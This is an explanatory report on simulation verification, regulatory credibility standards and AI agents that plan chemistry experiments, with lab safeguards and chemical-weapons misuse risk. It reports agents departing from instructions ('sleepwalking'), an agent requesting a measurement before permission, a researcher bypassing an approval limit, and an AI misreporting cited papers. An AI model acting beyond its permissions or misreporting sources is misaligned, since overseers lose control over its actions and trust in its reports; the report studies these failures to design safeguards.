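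The engineer then loads a real tray, measures how far the metal stretches, and calculates a stress of 240 megapascals. The simulated stress is 10% too low, so the calculation fails validation even though it passed verification. Using smaller elements will not fix this. The error may arise because the model supports the whole underside of the tray, while the real one rests on bone only in places.

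An agent's input file can cause verification or validation to fail. If the agent keeps the coarse elements, the answer is 200 because of a numerical error. If it specifies the tray's supports incorrectly, the program accurately solves the wrong problem. Among the silent errors described earlier, the 3-femtosecond time step was a verification failure, and the methane equation without the density was a validation failure.

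An agent can also make old evidence irrelevant. A company might validate its model with one input file and later have an agent write a new file for a larger tray. If the new file changes how the tray touches the bone, the earlier measurements no longer support the result, even though the program is the same. An analysis script written by the agent is new code and needs its own verification.

### How much evidence V&V 40 requires

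In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for physics-based models of medical devices. A company using the standard first states the question to be answered and the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will contribute to the answer. It then rates the model risk from the model influence (the weight of the simulation relative to other evidence) and the decision consequence (the harm that a wrong decision could do). The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence must be that the model is credible. If the company cannot obtain that evidence, it can give the model a smaller role.

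In a low-stakes case, a design team uses the tray simulation, together with tests of older trays, to choose which of three designs to build first. A mistake would delay the team by a few weeks, because every design still has to pass a physical fatigue test before it goes on sale. Checking the element size and comparing the results with one older tray would probably be enough, and an agent could write the simulation input for one engineer to review.

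At the high end, the company wants the simulation to replace the fatigue test. Nothing else would then catch an error, and a broken tray means another operation for the patient. Small errors in stress also become large errors in lifetime. Suppose the number of load cycles a tray survives falls with the tenth power of the stress, which is in the usual range for metals, and the model predicts 10 million cycles at 216 megapascals. At the real stress of 240, the tray would survive

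10 million × (216/240)¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 million cycles.

At about a million steps a year on each leg, that is a lifetime of three and a half years instead of ten. To predict the lifetime within a factor of two, the company needs to know the stress to within about 7%. It would have to measure stresses on several sizes and under several loads, test some trays until they break, and have a second analyst build the input independently.

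ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) gives a worked example of a use between these two, in which the simulation identifies the worst-case tray size for fatigue testing. Only the ranking of the sizes matters. If stress is proportional to load, entering twice the correct load doubles every stress and leaves the ranking unchanged. An error that affects one size more than the others is dangerous because it could change the ranking, and the company might then test a stronger tray and sell a weaker one untested.

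V&V 40 leaves it to the company to rate the risk. The committee wanted each organization to take responsibility for that judgement, according to *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work*, an article from NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation. NASA's Standard 7009 instead prescribes the level of each activity for each level of risk. Because a company has an interest in a low rating, V&V 40 works best when a regulator also reviews the rating.

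ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* makes a different objection, that a company can carry out every required activity and still not know the size of the error in the quantity that matters. ESRD sells simulation software, but the tray example supports its point. A report that the model "was validated" is little use to someone who needs to know whether the predicted peak stress is accurate to within 7%.

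### Predicting whether an impurity causes mutations

Traces of reactive chemicals and by-products remain in finished medicines, and some of them can damage DNA and so cause cancer. The usual laboratory check is the Ames test, in which technicians take bacteria that need a certain nutrient, expose them to the chemical, and count how many mutate and grow without the nutrient. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common technical standards for medicines. Its M7 guideline, *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), lets manufacturers begin with a computed prediction instead of the Ames test.

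The programs use (quantitative) structure-activity relationships, or (Q)SAR, to predict the outcome of the Ames test from the impurity's chemical structure. M7 calls for two kinds of program. Rule-based programs use specialists' descriptions of which chemical groups tend to react with DNA, while statistical programs use patterns that an algorithm has found in past test results.

EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023), published by the European Medicines Agency, explains what follows from the predictions:

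- If both are negative and the patient would take in at most 1 milligram of the impurity a day, no further test for genetic damage is necessary.
- Above 1 milligram a day in long-term treatment, the manufacturer could consider a minimum set of laboratory tests even if both predictions are negative.
- If a program finds a suspect chemical group, the manufacturer can run an Ames test or keep the impurity below a safe limit.
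- An Ames result overrules the predictions.

The default limit for lifetime use is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. Toxicologists derive such limits from the TD50, the daily dose that gives half the test animals tumours. They assume that risk is proportional to dose, so the dose for a risk of 1 in 100,000 is

TD50 × 0.00001/0.5 = TD50/50,000.

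A limit of 1.5 micrograms a day therefore corresponds to a TD50 of 75 milligrams a day, or 1.5 milligrams per kilogram for a 50-kilogram person. ICH calls the risk figure highly hypothetical and expects the real increase in risk to be much smaller. ICH also excludes some very potent families, including N-nitroso compounds, from the limit because even 1.5 micrograms of these might be too much.

#### Why one program is not enough

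A wrong negative prediction can let through 1 milligram of a mutagen a day, 667 times the limit. On the same cautious assumptions, the risk would be about 1 in 150.

The two kinds of program tend to fail for different reasons. A rule-based program misses a dangerous group if nobody has written a rule for it, and a statistical program is unreliable for structures unlike those in its training data. If each program missed 20% of mutagens independently, only 4% would get past both. But the rules and the statistical models are based partly on the same test results, so their errors overlap. With a correlation of 0.5 between the misses, 12% would get past both (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). Two programs of the same kind would probably share even more of their errors.

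Two language models are a poor substitute for this pair of programs because Hossain and colleagues found that such models often make the same mistakes. A general language model asked whether a molecule causes mutations would also have difficulty meeting the validation principles that M7 takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Under these principles, a model should have a defined quantity to predict, a disclosed algorithm, clear limits on the chemicals it covers, evidence of its accuracy and, if possible, an explanation based on chemical mechanism. An agent could still run two accepted programs and collect their output.

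#### What the expert adds

Expert review improved the predictions considerably in two industry surveys from before M7. *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* reports that at least 78% of negative predictions were correct at every participating company, and often more than 90% after expert review. Most of these companies relied mainly on a rule-based program. Today's programs use more data, so expert review may now improve predictions less.

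An expert is particularly important when a program reports that an impurity is outside the range of chemicals it can assess, because the manufacturer cannot treat that as a negative result. According to EMA, the expert can compare the impurity with similar chemicals that have Ames results, examine whether its structure could react with DNA, or run another validated program of the same kind. The expert should also question a negative prediction that conflicts with known chemistry, for instance if the molecule contains an aromatic amine, a well-known warning sign. But a chemist inspecting the structure and finding nothing suspicious is not a substitute for running the programs.

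#### Calculating whether the impurity is still there

M7 also accepts calculations of how much of an impurity the manufacturing process removes. For a drug taken at 100 milligrams a day, the 1.5-microgram limit allows 15 parts per million of the impurity. The manufacturer can rely on the calculation alone if the predicted level is below 1% of the limit, or 0.15 parts per million. To get below that level, an impurity that starts at 1% of the material would have to fall by a factor of about 67,000. If the predicted level is higher, the manufacturer has to measure the removal and show that less than 10% of the limit remains. When the impurity arises in the last step of the synthesis, a prediction alone is usually not enough.

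By the reasoning in V&V 40, a chemistry calculation with a hundredfold margin needs less support than one close to the limit. An agent that entered the wrong solubility could make the margin look much larger than it is, so a reviewer should check the solubility first.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted the same approach for AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers AI that produces information or data about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. FDA's official listing (2025) labels the document a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*, whose table of FDA documents runs into 2026, describes it as still pending finalization. Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules. FDA (2026) now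 writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order, which matters when searching for newer documents.

The guidance has seven steps. A company defines the question, defines the context of use, assesses the model risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results with any deviations, and decides whether the model is adequate. FDA illustrates the risk assessment with two invented cases:

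| Case | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect | high | high | high |
| An AI system checks how full every vial of an injectable drug is, and staff also measure a sample from each batch | low | high | medium |

The sample measurements reduce the risk because the decision no longer depends on the AI system alone, although an underfilled vial would be just as harmful. If the evidence for a model is too weak, a company can therefore add another kind of evidence instead of improving the model. It can also test more rigorously, add controls, change the method or give up that use of the model. For an agent that runs simulations, the easiest remedy may be a laboratory measurement.

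When a person works with the AI system, FDA wants the company to test the person and the system together. A company that relies on an expert to catch an agent's mistakes would need to show how many the expert catches. That number can be low, as the studies of human review showed.

The guidance excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't apply to an agent that screens candidate molecules. It also excludes AI that saves work without affecting patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. This second exclusion can cover drafting a submission, but it does not seem to cover writing the input for a simulation that supplies safety data, because a wrong input makes the result unreliable.

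### AI in nuclear safety cases

British nuclear operators must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adopting any further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They must set out their reasoning in a written safety case. In 2024, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and its American and Canadian counterparts published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications. The considerations are general principles and do not create separate requirements.

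*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a research paper rather than a regulator's position, shows how the principle could apply to complex models in safety-critical industries. It defines model risk as the expected consequence of wrong or unhelpful outputs and weighs this against the model's benefits, while recognising that existing practice also carries risk. Its example is a model that classifies X-ray images of welds.

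Suppose human inspectors miss 10 of every 100 flawed welds and a model misses 6. Rejecting the model because it makes mistakes would leave four more flawed welds in service. If inspectors could find three of the remaining six by rechecking the images with the lowest model confidence, and the operator can afford the extra work, the operator must add that check when adopting the model. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that prepares reactor simulations. The operator would compare its errors with those of human analysts and add every check that is worth its cost.

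### Input files written by a language model

None of the ASME, ICH and FDA documents above has a specific rule for simulation input files written by a language model. V&V 40 predates language-model agents, but it includes "use error", a mistake in setting up or running the simulation, among the things to check. FDA's definition of AI is broad enough to include a language model, but much of its draft concerns models that a company has trained for one task. For example, FDA asks for the training data, which a company that rents a commercial language model usually cannot supply.

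The closest official text is FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic products that had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. The firm had not validated its manufacturing process before selling its products, and its owner told inspectors that the agent had never mentioned this requirement. If the firm resumes production using AI, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent.

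The case was extreme, since inspectors also found insects and filth in the building. The letter applies manufacturing law, which does not cover simulations in general, and it does not specify how thorough the review has to be. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that until this is clear, quality staff have little reason to review less, even when a tool has proved reliable. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA plans guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

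Until there is a specific rule, the general duties apply, and a company answers for an agent's input file as it would for an employee's. The existing documents already ask for most of the people and records that such a file needs:

| Document | People | Records |
|---|---|---|
| ICH M7, with EMA's answers | an expert where a prediction is doubtful or outside a program's range | each prediction, any Ames result, the expert's reasoning; the program's name and version can be added |
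| FDA draft guidance | specialists who judge the model risk, ideally in early talks with FDA | the plan, the results, deviations, software changes and checks of the code |
| FDA warning letter | an authorized member of the firm's quality unit who clears AI output | accurate procedures and production records that comply with the rules |

For a simulation, the company should add the records of the agent's work listed in the previous section.

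How much the company has to show about the agent itself depends on when the agent stops writing. If it writes one input file that specialists then check and freeze, the language model has no further influence on the result. The company can then verify and validate the simulation in the usual way, and a later change of language model does not matter.

If the agent instead writes a new file for each case, the agent becomes part of the method. Suppose a company simulates blood flow through a heart valve for 500 patients, and 1% of the agent's files contain a silent error that the reviewer misses, so five patients have wrong results. By the sampling rule in the previous section, the company would need about 300 test cases without an undetected error to rule out an error rate that high, and about 300 more if it changed the language model. A fixed template, with software that fills in each patient's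 measurements, avoids most of this testing.

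## Instructions for laboratory robots

An agent can also write instructions for a laboratory robot, which carries them out by moving liquids and heating vessels. When a simulation goes wrong, the user can correct the input file and restart from a saved state, but when a robot puts the wrong liquid into a vial, the material is lost. The mixture may also boil over, catch fire or give off a toxic gas while someone is standing next to it.

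Researchers cannot repeat physical experiments as freely as simulations, because samples and instrument access are limited and each experiment takes time (*ChemWorld*, 2026). Most of the evidence on laboratory agents therefore comes from a few projects that each ran once, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### From a request to robot commands

Big Kahuna is a robot that dispenses chemicals into rows of vials, then heats and stirs them. A chemist who knows the reaction and an engineer who knows the robot normally plan its experiments together. This can take weeks, according to *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (PNNL, 2026). The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States built an agent, AutoLabs, to translate experiments into instructions for the robot. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes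 how the agent works and how well it did in tests.

One test request was for 24 battery electrolytes. Each vial holds half a millilitre of the solvent propylene carbonate, with one of three lithium salts and up to 1% of the additive ethylene carbonate. The additive comes as a 1% stock solution in the same solvent. The robot then has to stir the mixtures at 40°C for 30 minutes. Even this simple recipe needs dry equipment and good ventilation, because one of the salts, lithium hexafluorophosphate, can release toxic hydrogen fluoride on contact with moisture.

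AutoLabs handles the request in seven stages:

1. A supervising model hands the request to an agent that looks for gaps, such as an unstated concentration, and asks the user about them.
2. A calculation agent works out the amounts, with the help of functions written in Python. For an additive concentration c, half a millilitre needs 500 × (c/1%) microlitres of stock. At 0.4%, that is 200 microlitres of stock and 300 of pure solvent.
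3. An arrangement agent decides which chemicals go into which vials, using as few dispensing steps as possible.
4. A processing agent adds the heating, stirring and waiting times.
5. Another agent writes out the procedure in a fixed format. Each step adds a chemical, sets a value such as a temperature, or transfers material.
6. A self-check reviews the steps and corrects them.
7. The user selects hardware options such as the pipette tip. Mostly ordinary code then converts the steps into the file that drives the robot, and a person checks the procedure before the robot starts.

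Panapitiya and colleagues use code for the last conversion because a language model might get the format wrong. However, they specify the robot's limits, such as vial sizes and permitted settings, only in the model's written instructions, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a procedure will stay within those limits.

The stock solution was the hard part of this request. Models without reasoning, which are not trained to work through a problem before answering, treated the stock as pure ethylene carbonate. For the 0.4% vial, that mistake means adding 2 microlitres instead of 200, which makes the additive a hundred times too dilute. The robot would carry out this procedure without any sign of trouble, and the chemist might conclude that the additive has no effect.

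The calculation functions do not help if the model gives them the wrong input. For another experiment, the agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", and the function returned the wrong concentration. The functions also get the density of each liquid from a language model, and that density may be wrong, which would make the calculated volume wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Twenty versions of AutoLabs

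Panapitiya and colleagues compared 20 versions of the system on five experiments and ran each version ten times. The versions differed in whether they had one agent or several, whether the models could reason, whether they had the calculation functions, and which self-check they used. Nobody helped the agents during these runs. When an agent asked a question, a program told it to use its best judgement.

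| Experiment | Steps in the expert's version | Task | Furthest test on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol | physically run |
| 2 | 11 | the 24 electrolytes | physically run |
| 3 | 17 | a synthesis with aqueous ammonia, heated overnight | simulation mode |
| 4 | 21 | reactions of acids with alcohols, then dilution into a second set of vials | simulation mode |
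| 5 | 15 | similar reactions, timed to last from 15 to 150 minutes | simulation mode |

The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini. OpenAI has long since replaced both, so the differences between versions are more informative than the scores. The choice of model mattered most. With several agents, using the reasoning model o3-mini throughout reduced the error in the chemical amounts by 83%. The best version had an error of about 0.03, measured as the root-mean-square difference from the expert's amounts divided by the range of those amounts.

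This average can hide a serious mistake. In the electrolyte experiment, the liquid amounts range from 0 to 500 microlitres, so a score of 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of 15 microlitres. But the score would be the same if 99 of 100 amounts were exactly right and the other was off by 150 microlitres.

A guided self-check, which covers seven specific points such as whether the units are consistent and the waiting times are long enough, made the list of steps more accurate. An unguided self-check gives a model the whole procedure and conversation and asks it to look for any mistake, up to five times. This reduced the error in the amounts by 37% for a single agent without reasoning and by more than half for all other types, but it also split additions of water into unnecessary steps. Because the unguided check always ran on o3-mini, the improvement may come from the stronger model rather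 than the open-ended question.

Giving some versions validated procedures retrieved from three similar experiments had mixed results. In a version without calculation functions or self-checks, the F1 score for the steps, which falls when steps are missing or superfluous, rose by 0.044. In a version with functions and guided checks, it fell by 0.024, and the error in the amounts grew by 0.028, a large increase given that comparable versions had an average error of 0.09. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that the examples sometimes added irrelevant or conflicting instructions.

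The agents also tended to leave out steps that the request did not mention. They omitted cooling the plate to 25°C after heating about half the time when the request did not ask for it, but almost never when it did. In the timed experiment, a plate left at 80°C could burn the person who collects the vials, so a request should state how the experiment ends as well as how it begins.

### Errors that an expert missed

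The researchers then had three data scientists and software engineers work with AutoLabs. These users answered the agent's questions but did not correct its mistakes. On the easier experiments, the resulting procedures were less accurate than those the agent produced on its own, probably because some of the users' answers were unclear. The agent's questions are therefore not much of a safeguard if the user does not know the answers.

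A systems engineer who knew the robot well improved most of the procedures but still missed several errors. In experiment 3, the stirring commands were missing. In experiment 4, the caps and stirring speeds were on the wrong plates, and in experiment 5, one command set the stirring speed to zero. Such errors can spoil an experiment without stopping it. Pure methanol, one of the alcohols in experiment 4, boils at 65°C, so some of it would escape from an uncapped vial at 80°C, and the measured yields would be wrong. Panapitiya and colleagues think that experts overlook these steps because they concentrate on the chemicals.

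All five of the engineer's procedures loaded into the robot's software and ran in its simulation mode, in which the arms do not move. The robot physically ran only the two simplest experiments, and the paper reports no chemical analysis of the samples from those runs. AutoLabs can therefore write instructions that the robot accepts, but there is little evidence yet about what ends up in the vials.

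### 10,080 reactions and an unlikely additive

Molecule.one, a company with an automated chemistry laboratory, worked with OpenAI on a much larger project. It combined OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Maria, the agent that runs Molecule.one's laboratory. The aim was to improve the Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that uses copper to form the carbon–nitrogen bonds found in many medicines. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the system and the chemists divided the work:

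| Stage | GPT-5.4 and Maria | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | generated and ranked thousands of proposals | wrote the prompts and chose four proposals to test |
| Planning | turned the proposals into detailed laboratory instructions | corrected details and ruled out one solvent |
| Experiments | ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds | helped prepare chemicals and supplies |
| Analysis | analysed the first round and planned the second | reviewed the plans |
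| Confirmation | | repeated 14 reactions by hand |

The most successful proposal was to add TEMPO, a mild oxidant, when coupling boronic acids with primary sulfonamides, a combination that usually works poorly. The mean yield, as a share of the theoretical maximum, rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids and 83% of the sulfonamides.

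Because these reactions used only microliters of liquid, chemists repeated 14 pairs of starting materials at normal laboratory scale. TEMPO increased the yield for 11 of them and more than doubled it for eight. If TEMPO made no difference, the yield would increase for 11 or more of the 14 pairs only about 3% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but TEMPO does not help every pair, and the mean yield in the large screen is still low.

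The most important correction was removing dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), a common solvent, from the plan. The chemists feared it would react with the stronger oxidants they were using for comparison. Some strong oxidants react violently with DMSO. At this tiny scale, a reaction was more likely to spoil the comparison than to hurt anyone, but the same plan in a large flask could have been dangerous.

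Chemists were steering GPT-5.4 well before the experiments began. After each of three rounds of proposals, they reviewed a short list and gave the model new directions, according to *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, by Molecule.one's project lead, who writes as sjastrzebski. GPT-5.4 initially judged TEMPO unlikely to raise the yield and proposed it mainly as a way to study how the reaction works. The project lead thinks the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the discovery if there had been room for fewer experiments.

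OpenAI calls the system "near-autonomous" and says human judgement remained essential. Independent laboratories still need to reproduce the result. Molecule.one has published its protocols and bench-scale experiments, but its chief executive told R&D World that it has no plans to release the raw data from the large screen. Without that data, outsiders can repeat the reactions but cannot check how the system analysed the original ones.

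### Two incompatible ingredients

In October 2026, Molecule.one began a similar project with Google, using the model Gemini 4 Argon. The goal was a new one-pot reaction, with every step in the same container, that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins two common building blocks by a carbon–carbon bond. The system produced an idea within three days. It later planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, a news report in Ukrainian.

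Chemists reviewed and adjusted the plan, and the robots carried it out, but the nitrogen atom stayed in place. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, the chemists then found that two ingredients in nearly all 384 experiments were incompatible. Neither they nor the system had noticed this beforehand. As with an error in a simulation template, checking more of the individual experiments would not have helped, because almost all of them contained the same pair.

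One experiment without the problematic ingredient had worked. The chemists and the system replaced that ingredient, changed other conditions and tried again. This time 37 of 96 experiments succeeded, as did six of seven one-pot reactions in the final round. By 1 November, the team had shown that the reaction works with a broad range of starting materials. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says the whole project took 31 days.

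The AI system also misreported some of the papers it cited. Chemists reviewing such a plan should therefore look up the sources for any claim that two ingredients are safe or stable together. The reports do not suggest that the incompatible pair endangered anyone. But the chemists and the system had both approved the combination, and they could have made the same mistake with two chemicals that produce heat or toxic gas when mixed.

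### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent may also do something that nobody asked for. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* tested agents on a microscope that scans a surface with a very fine tip. Some agents departed from their instructions, a behavior the researchers call "sleepwalking". Models that answered questions about materials science well did poorly at operating the microscope. By the same logic, a high score on a written test of laboratory safety would not show that an agent works safely.

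A more recent experiment shows how software can contain such behaviour. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had an agent operate an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and measures the mass of their molecules. People had prepared 28 small reaction mixtures, most with different oxidants or amounts, to find out which produced the most 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene, an orange dye. The agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted them and decided which to repeat. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher.

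The agent could request a measurement but could not control the instrument directly. A researcher first had to approve the aim, the measurement method, the permitted samples and the maximum number of injections (each injection is one measurement), and then switch on the agent's permission to act. Software checked every request against these limits before passing it on.

The main record of the experiment contains 465 tool calls by the agent, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. In one, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had given permission. After the refusal, it posted its request for the researcher to approve. Three refusals stopped the agent from repeating an identical command, and three stopped it from measuring a sample already in the queue. The others concerned a duplicate campaign, an instrument in use and a full queue.

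The limits were less secure. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted to raise the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface did not allow this, so the change went directly into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval step. The maximum also did not cover 11 injections the agent had submitted before the researcher approved the campaign. Liu and colleagues never used the emergency stop during the experiment, and their software does not check whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

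### Separating capability from permission

What an agent is allowed to do should be decided separately from what it is able to do. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but that alone does not justify letting it heat a flask without approval. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, likewise argue that reliable synthesis usually depends on the tools, sensors and safety controls around the language model. The safeguards here protect people during legitimate experiments, and screening out harmful requests is a separate task.

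| Safeguard | Recorded failure that it caught or could have caught | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory limits | repeated requests for samples already in the queue | an amount that is too small |
| Incompatibility screening | DMSO with strong oxidants | pairs that are not on the list |
| Allowed actions | a measurement before the researcher gave permission | an allowed action at the wrong time |
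| Hardware limits | a stirring speed of zero | a wrong value within the permitted range |
| Staged approval | two incompatible ingredients in nearly 384 experiments | problems that appear only at a larger scale |
| Independent emergency stop | none in these projects | damage done before anyone reacts |

**Inventory limits.** Software should track how much of each chemical is available and how much the agent may use, and subtract every planned addition before the robot starts. A maximum alone would not catch the mistake with the electrolyte stock, because the faulty calculation uses too little: 0.06 millilitres in total, when the 24 vials need 6. The software should also compare the planned total with one that a person has worked out independently.

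An agent can be just as useful under a tight limit. Liu and colleagues replayed their saved measurements and let the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, choose which to see. When allowed eight injections, it found the best mixture in all three attempts. When allowed 28, enough for every sample, it went through the plate in order and reached the best mixture only on the 21st. These are few attempts on a single plate, but they suggest that a limit can make an agent choose more carefully.

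**Incompatibility screening.** Before an experiment, software can check every pair of ingredients against a list of dangerous or unsuitable combinations. One-pot reactions need this most, because all the ingredients can react with each other. Eight ingredients make 28 pairs, and new substances form during the reaction. A list would probably have flagged DMSO with a strong oxidant, but it might not have included the pair in the Google project, since the chemists did not recognise that problem either. If a pair appears in most experiments in a large plan, it is worth testing first by mixing the two alone in a vial and checking whether both remain intact.

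The screen should also cover the waste. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, separate wells held mixtures containing hydrogen peroxide, potassium permanganate, ammonium persulfate or sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. Hypochlorite can form toxic chloramines with ammonium salts, and permanganate makes hydrogen peroxide release oxygen and heat. Each well held only 0.2 millilitres, but a robot that empties many larger vessels into one container could create a hazard that checking each vessel separately would miss.

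**Allowed actions.** The agent should be able to choose only from a list of permitted operations, each with defined values. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* gives "heat gently" as an example of an instruction that software must turn into a precise, safe operation before any hardware acts. A person could define it as heating to at most 40°C, at no more than 2°C a minute, with the stirrer on. The agent should not be able to control the robot in any other way or edit the list. People also need a proper way to change the limits, or they will bypass the approval step, as the researcher in Toronto did.

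**Hardware limits** belong in the robot's own controller, where neither the agent nor a faulty procedure can change them. They include the highest temperature and pressure, the largest volume for each vial and the range of stirring speeds. AutoLabs' written instructions contain such limits, but a model can lose track of its instructions. AutoLabs' lead author told R&D World that this tended to happen in long conversations, which is why the team divided the work among several agents. A controller that blocks heating of an unstirred vial would have caught the stirring speed of zero if the plate was being heated at that point.

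**Staged approval.** A new procedure should run first in simulation mode, then with harmless liquids, then with a few real samples, and finally on a full plate. A person approves each stage after seeing the results of the previous one. In the Google project, a first batch of eight experiments would very probably have failed, and the chemists could have looked for the cause before using material on the other 376.

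A small first batch can also miss the experiment that matters. If the chemists had chosen the eight experiments at random, they would have had only a 2% chance of including the one that worked and pointed to the solution. Running the whole plate may therefore be reasonable when the materials are cheap and harmless, but the small batch is the better choice when they are dangerous or scarce.

Moving a reaction to a larger vessel needs a new approval, even if the reaction has worked many times at a small scale, because a reaction that stays cool in a few microlitres can overheat in a flask. A vessel ten times as wide, with the same shape, holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much surface to lose heat through.

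**Independent emergency stop.** The emergency stop in Liu and colleagues' system blocks new requests until a person releases it. Operations already in progress stay under the laboratory's control, so the people in the room need another way to halt them. A physical button should work even if the agent, the network or the control software has failed.

Cutting all the power can be unsafe. If a reaction is producing heat, the stirrer and the cooling may be keeping it under control. For each procedure, a person should decide in advance what an emergency stop turns off and what it leaves running. Usually the heaters and the pumps that add chemicals should stop, while the cooling, stirring and ventilation continue. The laboratory should test this with harmless liquids before the first real run. Nobody can press a stop button when the laboratory is empty, so an unattended experiment also needs temperature,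 pressure or gas sensors that trigger the same stop automatically.

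## Misuse of chemistry agents and the safeguards against it

Emergency stops and staged approvals prevent accidents when the user wants the experiment to be safe, but a user who wants to make something dangerous can approve every stage and ignore the stop button. Protection against that user has to come from the companies that provide the language models, the groups that build and host agents, and the businesses that sell chemicals or run experiments for customers.

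### A drug-design program turned towards toxicity

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons involved a drug-design program rather than a language model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines, had built the program to propose drug molecules. While the company was preparing a conference talk on how its technology could be misused, Fabio Urbina and colleagues made the program search for toxic molecules instead. They published the result in 2022.

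The search took less than six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). It produced tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some known and some new. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI in drug discovery. One of the paper's co-authors is from the university.

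The experiment ran entirely on a computer, and the toxicity values were predictions. Urbina told Chemistry World that some of them were bound to be false positives. The rarer such poisons are, the larger the share of flagged candidates that are false positives. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidates is really that toxic, and that the program flags 90% of these but also 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 candidates, it would flag 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than nine-tenths of the list would be wrong.

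### What a list of molecules does not supply

Someone with such a list still needs a synthesis that works, the starting materials, suitable equipment and the practical skill to do the work without being poisoned. Governments control many of the materials. The skill is hard to learn from a text because much of it is noticing when something is going wrong.

The chances of overcoming these obstacles multiply. Suppose an untrained person has a 10% chance of overcoming each of four independent obstacles. The chance of overcoming all four is 1 in 10,000. If an AI system completely removes one obstacle, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, and if it removes two, to 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree on the facts while one calls the increase in risk enormous and the other calls the remaining risk small.

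The sceptical view is that attackers gain little from AI's ability to invent new poisons. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, replied to Urbina and colleagues that the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons was unreasonable, since the world already has enough of them. An attacker who could make a new poison could presumably also make a known one. Agents also still make practical mistakes that an untrained attacker would be less likely than a chemist to notice, such as AutoLabs' faulty dilutions and the incompatible ingredients in Molecule.one's project with Google.

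The opposing view is that agents can lower several obstacles at once. The 2022 program only proposed molecules, while an agent can also search the literature, suggest a synthesis, explain a failed step and send instructions to a robot. Scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the international ban, conclude in their report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that such tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. The report gives particular attention to automated laboratories because they reduce the need for practical skill.

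The evidence from laboratories supports parts of both views. Molecule.one's robots ran far more reactions than a chemist could easily do by hand, but still depended on the company's staff. The advisers say automated laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research, though they expect wider use. For now, an attacker's access to a laboratory probably matters more than the quality of the agent's ideas. That could change if more laboratories accept remote orders from customers they have not checked.

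### What developers and governments say about the risk

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2. The company said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

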